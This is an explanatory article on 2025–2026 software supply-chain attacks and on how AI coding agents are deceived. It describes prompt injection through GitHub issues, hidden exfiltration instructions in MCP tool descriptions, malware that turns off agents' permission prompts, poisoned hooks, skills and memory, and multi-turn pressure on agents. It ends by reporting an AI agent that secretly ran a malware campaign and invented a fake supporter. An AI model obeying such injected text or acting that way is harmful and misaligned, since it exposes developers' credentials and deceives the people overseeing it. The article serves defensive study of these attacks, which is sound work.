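The attacks on axios and LiteLLM happened in the same month, but Datadog (2026) judged with reasonable confidence that they were unrelated, because the methods differed. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the axios attack to UNC1069, a group of North Korean attackers.

The attackers did work to gain the maintainer's trust, but they wanted access to his computer rather than a role in his project. Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer, wrote in a post-mortem that someone had approached him posing as the founder of a well-known company. The attackers had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited Saayman to a real workspace on Slack, a group chat service, where the channels looked busy and people shared LinkedIn posts.

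The next step was a video meeting on Microsoft Teams, for which Saayman's computer seemed to be missing some software. Willison (2026), in *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering*, quotes Saayman's explanation that he installed the missing item because he presumed it had to do with Teams. The program gave the attackers remote control of his machine. Willison, also an open-source developer, found the trick very convincing. He often has to install meeting software at the last moment, and clicks "yes" to everything to avoid being late.

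The attackers published two malicious versions of axios on 31 March. They also used the maintainer's account to delete users' warnings, until another contributor raised the alarm and contacted npm. npm removed both versions about three hours after the first appeared.

VentureBeat reports that axios had adopted the protections that followed the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, but an older, long-lived token still worked and the attackers used it. Likhith notes that the resulting malicious versions lacked provenance, a signed record of which source code and build process produced a package. A program that compared them with earlier axios releases could have spotted the difference.

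### ChainDrop, and why the counts differ

The next big outbreak lacked that clue. On 4 August 2026, someone took over the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintains keyv and several related packages. Keyv is a small storage library with about 150 million downloads a week. Cycode (2026) stresses that Wray was a victim and says that how the attacker got into his account is unconfirmed.

The attacker added malware to Wray's projects and let their normal release pipelines publish it, so the bad versions had valid provenance. The signed record correctly showed which source code they came from, but the attacker had written part of that code. The libraries still worked as before, so users had no reason to suspect anything.

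The malware was a worm that StepSecurity named ChainDrop. It searched victims' machines for credentials, altered the settings of their AI coding tools and used stolen credentials to corrupt more packages. The bad version of keyv appeared at 09:35 UTC. According to Likhith's timeline, a corrupted version of an unrelated package was on npm three minutes later. The first public warning came at 10:17, and npm began removing bad versions at 10:39. By 13:20 the worm had reached packages from more than a dozen organisations, including 141 packages from ServiceTitan, which makes software for tradespeople.

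Published counts for ChainDrop range from about 400 to more than 2,200, according to Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Most of the difference comes from confusing packages with versions. The worm often added malware to dozens of old versions of one package and republished them.

| Source | Packages | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Likhith, up to 13:20 UTC on 4 August | 444 | 2,212 |
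| Integrity360 (2026) | 452 | 2,251 |
| Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* | Over 430 | Not given |
| CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages* (2026) | Not given | Over 1,300 |
| TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* | Over 1,300 | Not given |

Singapore's cybersecurity agency probably relied on an incomplete early count of versions, and TechRadar seems to have mistaken that number for a count of packages. The best estimate is around 450 packages and 2,250 versions. Worms like this one have corrupted hundreds of packages at a time, and only the number of versions has reached the thousands.

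The two billion monthly installs in Muncaster's headline are the normal traffic of the affected packages, and most of those installs would have fetched older, clean versions. The figure indicates how many people the attack might have reached, but none of these sources establishes the actual number.

Nobody had publicly identified the attacker when Hive Pro's *ChainDrop* (2026) appeared that month. The worm's code had been public since May, so its resemblance to Shai-Hulud is weak evidence of who used it.

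Cases reported since then have been much smaller. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September Aikido found an older Shai-Hulud payload in four npm releases, 111 days after it had last seen one. In October, *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) described eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. Those packages took three years to reach 40,000 downloads. LiteLLM's malicious versions had three times as many in two and a half hours, because the attackers had taken over a package that people already used.

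### Why a few hours are enough

Outsiders detected all the attacks in this table within two hours, which is impressive given how many new packages and versions the registries receive.

| Attack | Time to first public report | Time to removal or quarantine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, 24 March 2026 | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min | PyPI |
| Telnyx, 27 March 2026 | 1 h 45 min | 3 h 42 min | PyPI |
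| TanStack, 11 May 2026 | About 30 min | Not given | TanStack |
| keyv (ChainDrop), 4 August 2026 | 42 min | About 1 h 40 min | Likhith |

But the malware needs only moments on each machine, and it often runs during installation. LiteLLM's bad versions averaged about 780 downloads a minute. If that rate was steady, about 62,000 downloads, more than half of the eventual total, came before PyPI received its first report. Each extra hour online would have added about 47,000.

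Removing a bad version prevents new thefts, but the attacker keeps the secrets already stolen. Aqua missed some credentials after the theft in February, so TeamPCP still had enough access to attack Trivy's users in March. Victims have to find and replace every password and token that the malware could have read. ChainDrop made this risky by leaving behind a program that reacted when the owner cancelled a stolen GitHub token. Likhith advises victims to remove that program first.

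The downloads accumulate so quickly because many installs are automatic. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally has around 1,700 installs a minute, many of them with no fixed version. Trend Micro notes that many people get LiteLLM without choosing it, because other software, including coding agents, installs it as a dependency. In those cases, nobody decides to trust the new release or checks it before it runs. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, escaped the attack because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies and so didn't pull in the new release.

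## How are coding agents deceived by the code they read and install?

A corrupted package can steal passwords whether a developer or her agent runs the install command. An agent may also act on instructions in a stranger's bug report, a downloaded project's settings file or a tool's description. It may try to install a package that does not exist, and an attacker can then publish malicious code under that name.

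The damage depends largely on what the agent can access. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that many developers let agents run commands with the developer's full permissions and without asking first. In a build pipeline, usually nobody is present to approve the agent's commands.

### Cline: a bug report that gives orders

GitHub users report bugs and ask questions by opening issues, which are public messages attached to a project. Popular projects get more issues than their maintainers can read, so some have an agent sort and answer them. On 21 December 2025, the team behind Cline, an open-source coding agent with about 5 million installs, set up Anthropic's Claude Code to do this. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands.

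In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) describes how he found the flaw later that month. The job copied each issue's title straight into the model's instructions, mixing a stranger's words with Cline's own. Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, using a title that made installing a certain package look like a routine step. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made. The package's install script ran immediately, before the model could have inspected it.

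The job could read Cline's code and write on issues, and the only secret it could reach directly was the key for the AI model. But it shared a store of temporary files with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could use contaminated files to get from one job to the other, as happened at TanStack three months later. The nightly job's publishing tokens also worked for Cline's regular releases, so one issue could have led to an update that developers' machines would install automatically.

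Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. He sent several emails and a message to Cline's chief executive but got no useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes.

By then someone else had probably got in. Khan saw signs of tampering in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists test issues that an unknown account opened and closed up to 31 January. On 10 February an anonymous emailer told Khan that they had working credentials for publishing Cline. He passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced every token.

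Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. According to its post-mortem, npm's management page had shown no active tokens, so the team believed the exposed token was gone. On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The bad version was available for about eight hours.

Its only change was an install script that added OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, to the user's computer. Cline calls this harmless, which is too generous because users had not asked for the agent, but the intruder could have used the same access to steal passwords and did not. Cline had successfully replaced the tokens for its code editor extension, and found no unauthorised releases of it.

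The attack on Cline probably began with prompt injection, and it may be the first supply chain attack to do so, as people often claim. Someone did publish an unauthorised release, and Khan, who considers the issue-sorting job the most obvious way in, showed in tests that this route worked on a copy. But SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the intruder stole the token, so the link between that route and the release is an inference.

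### The same weakness at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

Cline had given its agent unusually broad permissions, but the companies that make the agents had similar vulnerabilities. In December 2025 Aikido warned about build pipelines that pass text from strangers to an agent with access to secrets. Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, was among those affected, and Google fixed the problem within four days.

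Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action runs Claude in build pipelines. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how a single GitHub issue could have let an attacker take over a public repository that used the action. Anthropic's own repository for the action ran the same kind of job, so an attacker might have corrupted the action and then the projects that relied on it (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic fixed the central flaw within four days of RyotaK's report in January, rated the problems 7.8 out of 10 for severity and tightened the action's security further that spring. Microsoft (2026) also found that the action could expose a pipeline's secrets when Claude processed untrusted issues.

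RyotaK's own attack was a demonstration. He adds, however, that real attackers had already exploited variants of the misconfigurations he describes.

The broadest comparison so far comes from Elad Meged of the security company Novee, who presented his work at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. He tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, each in its maker's own repository and with its default settings, so customer mistakes could not explain what he found. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged obtained secrets from the vendors' pipelines, but through a different failure in each product.

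| Agent | What failed | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A safety check approved a command that could run other code. After Anthropic's fixes, Meged twice found new ways to get secrets out. | Patched the flaws and added new security features |
| Gemini CLI | A program started by the agent could read secrets that Google had tried to keep from it. | Redesigned how the agent decides what to trust |
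| Codex | A first pass could leave instructions that a second pass, with more privileges, treated as trusted. | Split the two passes into isolated jobs |

These findings don't support a ranking. Meged found more flaws in Claude Code partly because he went back to it after each repair, and Witts gives no success rates for any of the three. Google rated its own flaw 10 out of 10, but that rating measures how much harm a successful attack could do, not how often an attack deceives the model.

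In each product, one component marked something as safe, and a later component relied on that label while doing something more dangerous. A model that was better at spotting suspicious requests would help with only part of this problem. In the Gemini case, for instance, a program could still read secrets that it should not have had.

All three companies patched the flaws. According to PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD*, no one had confirmed widespread exploitation when Meged disclosed them. In November, Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, demonstrated a route from the job that labels Codex's issues toward the published Codex package.

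An agent on a personal computer has the same difficulty with project files and documentation. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, in which a clean-looking repository could lead Claude Code to give an attacker access to the developer's machine. This puts the developer's own passwords and keys at risk, rather than a pipeline's.

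### SANDWORM_MODE: a tool with a hidden purpose

An attacker who has already got malware onto a computer can also change the coding agent itself. Coding agents accept extensions that give them new instructions or tools. One common kind is an MCP server, which provides tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside programs. The model reads a description of each tool to learn what it does and how to use it, but users seldom see these descriptions.

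The SANDWORM_MODE campaign of February 2026 exploited that. The attackers published npm packages with names similar to those of popular packages. According to SecurityWeek, some imitated AI tools such as Claude Code and OpenClaw. Raj (2026) reports in *SANDWORM_MODE* that the malware in the packages looked for assistants such as Claude Code, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf, and added a rogue MCP server to the settings of each one it found.

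The server's tool descriptions contained hidden instructions for the model to collect the user's login keys and cloud credentials, pass them to the tool and keep quiet about it. The attackers presented this as preparation the tool needed to work. A model has good reason to take such text seriously, because it can't use any tool without following its description. Malware had installed the server, but nothing in the description showed this, so the developer appeared to have installed it.

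The trick may have achieved very little. The server only saved the credentials in a file on the victim's own computer, and Raj found no code that sent the file anywhere. He suggests that the feature was unfinished, or that the attackers planned to collect the file later. He analyzed the malware's code, which does not show whether any assistant followed the instructions. The attackers also had little need for the assistants, because ordinary code in the same packages already stole passwords, tokens and cryptocurrency keys and sent them out.

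Raj's employer, Endor Labs, says its scanner flagged the packages within two to five minutes of publication. That protected the scanner's users, but other people could still install the packages until npm removed them. The obvious signs were unrelated to AI: large blocks of scrambled code, and one author publishing many similarly named packages in a short time.

### Miasma: settings that run by themselves

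Later attackers found that they often didn't need to persuade the model. Many coding tools let a project include its own settings, and some of these settings are hooks, which are commands that run automatically when a particular event happens. A team might use a hook to prepare a test database whenever someone starts work, but an attacker can use one to start malware.

The version of Shai-Hulud that spread in May 2026 already did this on machines it had infected. It added hooks to Claude Code and automatic tasks to the code editor VS Code, and according to Akamai, both remained after the victim uninstalled the malicious package. The next worm, Miasma, put such settings in public projects, where they could infect the machine of anyone who downloaded the source code.

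Miasma began spreading in late May. By 9 June it had corrupted 32 of Red Hat's npm packages and 57 others, and 73 Microsoft repositories had been disabled as a result, according to Dataminr (2026). On 3 June it also began using stolen tokens to write directly to projects on GitHub. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) found that each project infected this way contained one large malicious program and several small settings files that would start it.

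In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, a hook started the malware at the beginning of a session. In VS Code, a task started it when someone opened the folder. The worm also replaced some projects' test command. Only the attack on Cursor, an AI code editor, relied on deceiving a model. It used a project rule stating that the agent had to run the program to set up the project.

Miasma mostly attacked the software around AI agents, although it is usually called an attack on the agents themselves. The hook ran before Claude or Gemini had received any request, so neither model chose to run the command. Better training against prompt injection would have protected only the Cursor users.

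Downloading an infected project was safe, but opening it in one of these tools ran the malware. Developers have long assumed, reasonably, that they can look at source code without running it. The malware searched for credentials and used any GitHub token it found to infect more projects. In one case it reached five repositories belonging to the same maintainer in 49 seconds.

The cleanup was slow. On 5 June SafeDep published a list of 123 infected repositories. Six days later, 86 of them (70 percent) still contained the malware, according to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* (2026). Another 21, including Microsoft's, were clean, and 16 had disappeared or become private. The repositories still infected belonged mostly to individuals and small teams, and included a Nigerian bank's website and coursework by students at the University of Chile.

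Some owners thought they had removed the worm from a repository when it was still in other branches, which are parallel versions of the same project. The worm infected every branch it could reach. The maintainers of MeterSphere, a software testing platform, cleaned the main branch of one repository on 8 June, but three other branches still held the malware on 11 June.

The maintainer whose five repositories Miasma infected had replaced his tokens and rebuilt both of his laptops from scratch in May. But a GitHub token from January still worked because he had not revoked the broader authorisation behind it. SafeDep thinks the attackers most likely stole the token through the TanStack attack.

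An unknown person published what appeared to be Miasma's complete code on 9 June. Dataminr found that it could target 15 AI coding agents.

SC Media reports that IronWorm, another self-spreading program from June, hit 57 projects across nine organisations and stole AI-related secrets along with developers' other credentials. Keys for AI services are worth stealing because a thief can use them to run expensive models at the victim's expense. *IronWorm Returns as jscrambler, Rustier Than Ever* (Satou, 2026) describes a new version that appeared on 11 July in five releases of jscrambler, an npm package for protecting JavaScript code. The first version ran only on Linux, but this one also worked on macOS and Windows.

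### What a trust prompt can and can't do

To guard against malicious project settings, coding tools usually ask developers whether they trust a folder before loading its settings. This gives a careful developer a chance to stop, but the question is hard to answer well. As Datadog Security Labs points out, a project can run code through hooks, extensions, editor tasks and many other features. The developer would have to check all of them, because an attacker could hide malicious code in any one.

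The user's answer to the trust question also lasts too long. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* found that in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, trusting a folder once also covers later changes to it. Mindgard sells security testing for AI, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but it says the vendors confirmed that the products are meant to work this way. Suppose Priya trusted a project in January, when it was harmless, and Miasma infected it in June. Her next update would bring in the malicious settings, and the agent would not ask her again.

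Build pipelines cannot rely on a prompt, and an attacker there may not need to corrupt the project first. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026) records a flaw in the Claude Code GitHub Action that let a pull request supply its own settings for Claude, so a stranger who proposed a change could also alter the agent that examined it. Anthropic's fix restores the settings from the project's existing code before Claude starts. This is safer than asking the model to be suspicious, because the stranger's settings never load.

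### Nx: malware that asks the victim's AI for help

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building JavaScript projects. The malware ran during installation and looked for AI command-line tools on the machine. If it found Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, it prompted the tool to search the computer for files likely to contain secrets. SafeDep reports that the attack affected 2,180 GitHub accounts and 7,200 repositories.

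The Nx malware started the tools with their permission prompts turned off and entered its request where the user normally would. This was not quite prompt injection, which in Cline's case meant hiding the attacker's words in material the model was supposed to examine. A model cannot reliably tell whether its user wrote a request. It can only judge whether the request looks harmful, and developers sometimes have legitimate reasons to list the files that contain their keys.

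The security company Wiz studied the stolen data and reported that the AI searches succeeded in hundreds of cases and that the providers' safeguards blocked some others. Even when an assistant refused, the victim could still lose GitHub and npm tokens, because the malware also collected those with ordinary code.

An attacker may use a victim's AI tool to search for secrets because it saves work. An ordinary program looks in the places its author thought of, while a model can recognise a promising file with an unusual name. Security software may also treat activity by a developer's own assistant as normal. The drawback is that the attacker does not know which tools a victim has or how those tools will respond.

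### Amazon Q: a bad instruction in an official release

A month earlier, an intruder had put a destructive instruction inside an AI tool itself, the VS Code extension for Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. The tech news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that the instruction was to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon then published the altered code as version 1.84.0 of the extension, which had close to a million installs.

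Amazon traced the intrusion to a GitHub token in its build system that had more permissions than it needed. It said a mistake in the added code prevented the instruction from running and that no customer's resources were affected. It withdrew the version and released a clean one. The intruder told 404 Media they had wanted to embarrass Amazon over its security, not to destroy anything.

Users could hardly have avoided this by being more careful, because the extension came from Amazon through the official channel. The main defence was Amazon's own checks before release, which missed a plain English instruction to delete things. A scanner built to find malicious program code may not flag such an instruction, even though it can have the same effect as code when read by an agent that can run commands.

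### Packages that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. A model writes what is likely to come next, which can include a plausible name that nobody has ever used. Normally the install command fails. But an attacker who notices that models keep inventing the same name can register it and wait for someone to install it. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation called this slopsquatting, by analogy with typosquatting.

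The best-known measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist is *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then compared every package the models named with lists of real ones. Of 2.23 million package names, 19.7 percent did not exist. The average was about 5 percent for commercial models and about 22 percent for open ones. The models invented more than 205,000 different names.

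An attacker cares less about that total than about repetition, because a name that appears only once is useless. The researchers therefore took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each ten more times. Of the invented names, 43 percent reappeared in all ten runs and 39 percent in none. Anyone can find the recurring names by running the same prompts on the same models.

These rates are out of date, because they come from 2023 and 2024 models that wrote code without looking anything up. Today's agents can search a registry or try the install command and see it fail, so an invented package name often does no harm. But these checks only protect a user until someone registers the name. After that, the search finds a package and the installation succeeds, and the agent may take both as signs that the name was right.

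People do install such packages. In 2023, the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli, although no package existed under that name. He registered an empty one, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. He also found instructions to install it in one of Alibaba's projects. Some of the downloads were surely automatic copies by other services, but Alibaba's instructions showed that real developers had missed the mistake.

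Invented package names can also spread through instruction files written for coding agents. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, the Aikido researcher, described how a made-up JavaScript package, react-codeshift, appeared in such files. Developers had copied the files into more than 200 repositories, so an agent could find the name there without inventing it itself. Eriksen registered the package before an attacker could.

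## Can an AI agent be won over slowly, as a human maintainer can?

Most of the attacks on agents described so far needed the agent to encounter only one malicious item, such as a bug report or an infected folder. The XZ Utils campaign took 29 months and worked partly because Lasse Collin remembered how much Jia Tan had helped him, whereas an agent may not remember a contributor's past help.

Suppose Tomas lets an agent review and merge changes to datewren. In the simplest setup, the agent starts each session with only the pull request, the code and its instructions, so a stranger who has sent fifty good fixes gets no credit for them. To win its trust slowly, an attacker would have to influence the records the agent consults: its saved memory, the project's instruction files, its list of approved tools, or any score it looks up for contributors.

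| Lever | Human maintainer | Agent that starts afresh | Agent that keeps records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | Wants to repay months of help | Nothing carries over | Matters only if its notes mention the help |
| Fatigue | Checks less and welcomes a successor | Does not tire, but may give way in a long conversation | Same, and a bad decision may stay in its notes |
| Social pressure | Feels guilty or outnumbered | Can work within one conversation | Concessions can outlast the conversation |
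| Reputation | Trusts a familiar name | Matters only if it looks up the contributor | Past approvals and scores carry over |

Many coding agents now keep records. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Claude Code automatically loads a project's instruction files and keeps a separate memory folder for each project. Another agent, Hermes, scans every instruction file for signs of prompt injection and rejects the whole file if it finds any.

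Of the ways to win over a human maintainer, building a reputation would probably work most easily on an agent too, because an agent can look up the same public history that a person would. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier research that links the acceptance of a pull request to the author's project membership and past contributions, and the speed of review to the author's relationship with the reviewer. Nobody seems to have measured how much a good record sways an agent's verdict.

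Newcomers can also convince people without an established reputation. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 82 percent of respondents said a professional response to feedback strongly influenced whether they took a newcomer's AI-written change seriously, and 81 percent said the same of proper testing evidence. A newcomer can provide both within a single pull request.

### Guilt, pressure and persistence

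The closest test of emotional pressure on an agent is *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). In a live laboratory, several agents were given email accounts, a chat server and lasting memory, and twenty researchers tried to break them over two weeks. One agent, Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, had published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of the six complained and rejected each remedy as inadequate.

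Ash agreed first to remove the names, then to delete entries from its memory, and then to leave the server. It refused to erase its whole memory file. When its owner told it to stay, it immediately agreed. The complaint was justified at first, which may be why the pressure worked. In another of the study's tests, the agents recognised a manipulation attempt and rejected it. These are individual cases from an exploratory study, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

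In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one agent tried to influence another into approving something that broke the rules: a privacy proposal, a flawed report or code with a known type of vulnerability. The reviewing agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B or GPT-5.4 mini, and each side could send at most four messages. The researchers compared approval rates with those for an agent that made the same request without trying to influence the reviewer.

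Across the three settings, telling the requesting agent to persuade raised approvals by 19 percentage points, compared with 31 for deception and 6 for threats. Persuasion worked best in code review. These increases partly reflect persistence, because the requesting agent could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision. The persuasion figure also doesn't measure the effect of honest persuasion alone, since 57 percent of those conversations contained a false claim despite instructions not to lie.

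Reviewers resisted open pressure better than false information. When they rejected a request after a threat, they mentioned the threat 80 percent of the time and usually said it had no bearing on their decision. In code review, however, they sometimes repeated as fact the author's claims about how the software would be deployed, though the author could not have known this. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) describes a similar failure in a scheduling experiment, where agents changed existing commitments because another agent said a booking had been cancelled, sometimes after noting that nobody had verified this.

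Most experiments on longer conversations test whether an attacker can get a model to do something forbidden. *PsychoPass* (2026) covers 7,525 conversations in which an attacker gradually escalated its requests to one of four smaller models. The attacks succeeded 70 percent of the time, and the successful ones took 3.3 turns on average. *AgentLAB* (2026) found that the success rate against GPT-4o, now an old model, rose to about 80 percent when the attacker had up to five turns. These results show that a model may comply after first refusing, but the conversations lasted only minutes, and none of the experiments tested an attacker who does two years of honest work before a betrayal.

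### Extensions that change after approval

A slow attack on an agent's list of approved tools has already happened, although it took days rather than years. It used skills, which are agent extensions made up mainly of written instructions for a task. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, an attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and offered them under a similar name on skills.sh, a public registry run by Vercel.

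| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker sets up an imitation of Paperclip's GitHub organisation |
| 5 July | The copied skills appear on skills.sh, still harmless |
| 11 July | The attacker adds malicious setup instructions; the skills are eighth on the registry's trending list |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove them, within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

The malicious instructions led agents to run a program that searched for passwords and keys. By the time the skills were removed, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole group. Zenity stresses that this figure counts installs, not people, and that it does not know the number of victims. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that anyone who had installed the skills still had to delete them by hand.

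The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI that July. Outside researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills lasted 22 days. Many experienced researchers look for bad code on PyPI, but apparently far fewer people were checking plain-language instructions on skills.sh.

An attacker can also use an extension to deliver hooks, the automatic commands that Miasma used to start its malware. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a harmless plugin later receives an update that adds a malicious hook. In the paper's example, Claude Code loaded the new hooks without notifying the user or asking for approval. As with trusted folders, the user's earlier approval still covered the changed contents.

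The team made 1,000 test runs with seven agent programs and five AI models or services. The attack had its full intended effect in 77 percent of runs, ranging from 52.5 percent for Claude Code to 92.5 percent for Hermes. Hermes did worst even though it carefully scans its instruction files, because the attack uses a hook, which does not depend on prompt injection. Changing the model made no difference in OpenAI's Codex and little in Claude Code.

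These rates assume that the victim has installed the plugin and received the update, so they don't measure how often a real attacker would get that far. Many attacks failed because of restrictions on network and file access. Scanning was less reliable. Three methods together missed 47.5 percent of the malicious files.

### Planting something in an agent's memory

An attacker can also try to influence what an agent saves about its user or project. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) gave six models documents designed to make them save a false memory, then tested whether that memory affected a later conversation without the document.

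The models differed greatly in how often they saved the false memory. When it was meant to change an agent's later actions, GPT-5.5 saved it in 91.5 percent of tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5 percent. The models differed less in how often they acted on a saved memory, doing so 60 to 89 percent of the time when it was relevant to the new task and the system supplied it. Over the whole sequence, the attack succeeded in 3 to 66 percent of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5 percent of unrelated ones.

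*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single planted instruction through many later sessions. It tested five memory systems with the model GPT-5.6 Luna on office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction at least once in a later session.

| Memory system | Ordinary wording | Wording tuned by an AI model | With about 50 harmless sessions already in memory |
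|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46 | 71 | 31 |
| Graphiti | 25 | 30 | 13 |
| Letta | 17 | 51 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 15 | 40 | 22 |
| Memora | 39 | 67 | 45 |

The last column also mixes different kinds of task, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. But when Yang and colleagues compared mixed tasks with and without the earlier history, the history reduced the effect in every system. At most, the agent followed the planted instruction in about 5 percent of later tasks. The effect faded over time in four of the five systems.

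A long harmless history made the attack harder in this experiment, whereas it helped Jia Tan. In these memory systems, old entries draw the agent's attention away from the planted one. But the harmless sessions had nothing to do with the attacker, so the experiment does not show whether fifty notes saying that a contributor is reliable would make an agent more lenient towards them.

Coding agents seem to protect their instruction files better than their other notes. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with four models and found that outside text rarely got an agent to overwrite its instruction files. Malicious instructions already in those files could affect later sessions, at rates that varied widely by model and goal.

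Attackers have other ways to reach agents' memory files. Gadgil and colleagues cite a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious npm package altered Claude Code's memory, a route Anthropic has since closed. They also cite a real campaign, documented by Snyk, in which malicious skills changed these files so that the attack would persist.

Even a planted file sometimes has little effect. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) wrote project files that told agents to leave out security checks, and tested them on 36 programming tasks. The share of secure code changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern across Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode with two other models. However, some agents that correctly identified the file as an attack still wrote vulnerable code.

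Turning memory off would remove this route, but the agent would have to relearn the project every time. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that saving and retrieving information freely makes agents better at long tasks but also easier to poison.

Shapira and colleagues also ran the experiment that most resembles a trust-building campaign. A researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded it to help write rules for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the rules in its memory, but the researcher could still edit them. Later versions led Ash to remove people from the server and try to shut down other agents. As with the skills, the agent had accepted something harmless and kept trusting it after an outsider changed it.

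### Has anyone cultivated an agent for months?

There is no public case of an attacker spending months winning the trust of an agent with maintainer powers. Even simpler claims lack good evidence. In *The Package Was Not Hiding Malware. It Was Training the Reviewer*, an analysis for the security newsletter AlphaHunt, Wes (2026) says public reports do not prove that North Korea's npm attackers have got an AI reviewer to approve malware. It is also unknown how often the text in a malicious package has changed a real reviewer's verdict.

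The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that the attack would fail. Few projects have given agents real authority for as long as the XZ campaign lasted, so a similar attempt might be under way with the attacker still making honest contributions.

An attack on an agent could also be harder to reconstruct. Investigators could date the pressure on Collin because it took place on a public mailing list. An agent's memory and session logs are usually private, and its owner may delete them while cleaning up after the attack.

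Attackers may also have had little reason to be patient. One issue was probably enough to get into Cline's release process, and a changed hook works regardless of what the model does. If projects close these quick routes, attackers will have more reason to try slow ones.

### Why an agent might be harder to win over

An agent has advantages over Collin. It does not get ill or lonely, it can examine the thousandth pull request as thoroughly as the first, and it can reread a contributor's entire history in minutes. If Tomas suspects that someone has manipulated his agent, he can erase its memory and restore an earlier copy.

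An AI agent can miss a slow attack even when it rereads the full history. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested Claude models on attacks spread over many sessions. One detector judged each session separately, and another read the full log. Both lost roughly half their ability to find attacks when tested on a harder set, rewritten so that the individual sessions looked innocent. The full log fitted easily within the model's reading limit, so lack of space did not cause the drop.

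A third detector, which kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments, performed well on both sets. The study is small, with 54 scenarios in each set, and Azarafrooz had not tried to improve the prompts. It still suggests that an agent needs a good way to choose what to remember. However, the early XZ patches contained nothing malicious, so even careful rereading would not have exposed the attack.

Resetting an agent also erases what it has learned about whom to distrust. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash detected that a researcher had taken its owner's display name, and refused to cooperate. When the researcher opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation, Ash accepted the false identity and followed instructions to delete its own files. A project that regularly resets its agent would therefore need to keep a record of past refusals somewhere that outsiders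 can't edit.

The most serious disadvantage is that many projects may use the same model. Jia Tan spent years gaining Collin's trust, but this gave him no authority over other maintainers' projects. An attacker who finds a weakness in a widely used agent may be able to exploit it in every project that gives the agent similar powers. Different models can share weaknesses too. Yang and colleagues tuned their wording against one model and found that it also strongly affected three others. Pulipaka and colleagues used a reusable template against models from several companies.

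Shared models also make weaknesses easier to fix. A company that fixes one can protect all the projects that install the update, whereas thousands of human maintainers would each have to learn about a new trick and remember it when tired. But the fix does not remove false entries already in an agent's memory, or withdraw approval from a plugin that has since changed.

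## Can an AI agent run a campaign against a maintainer by itself?

In July 2026, an AI agent spent 34 hours trying to get malware into a stranger's open-source project. It wrote the code, emailed the maintainer, argued with a critic and invented a second person to take its side. No human had asked it to do this. The people it wrote to turned it down without knowing they were dealing with an AI model.

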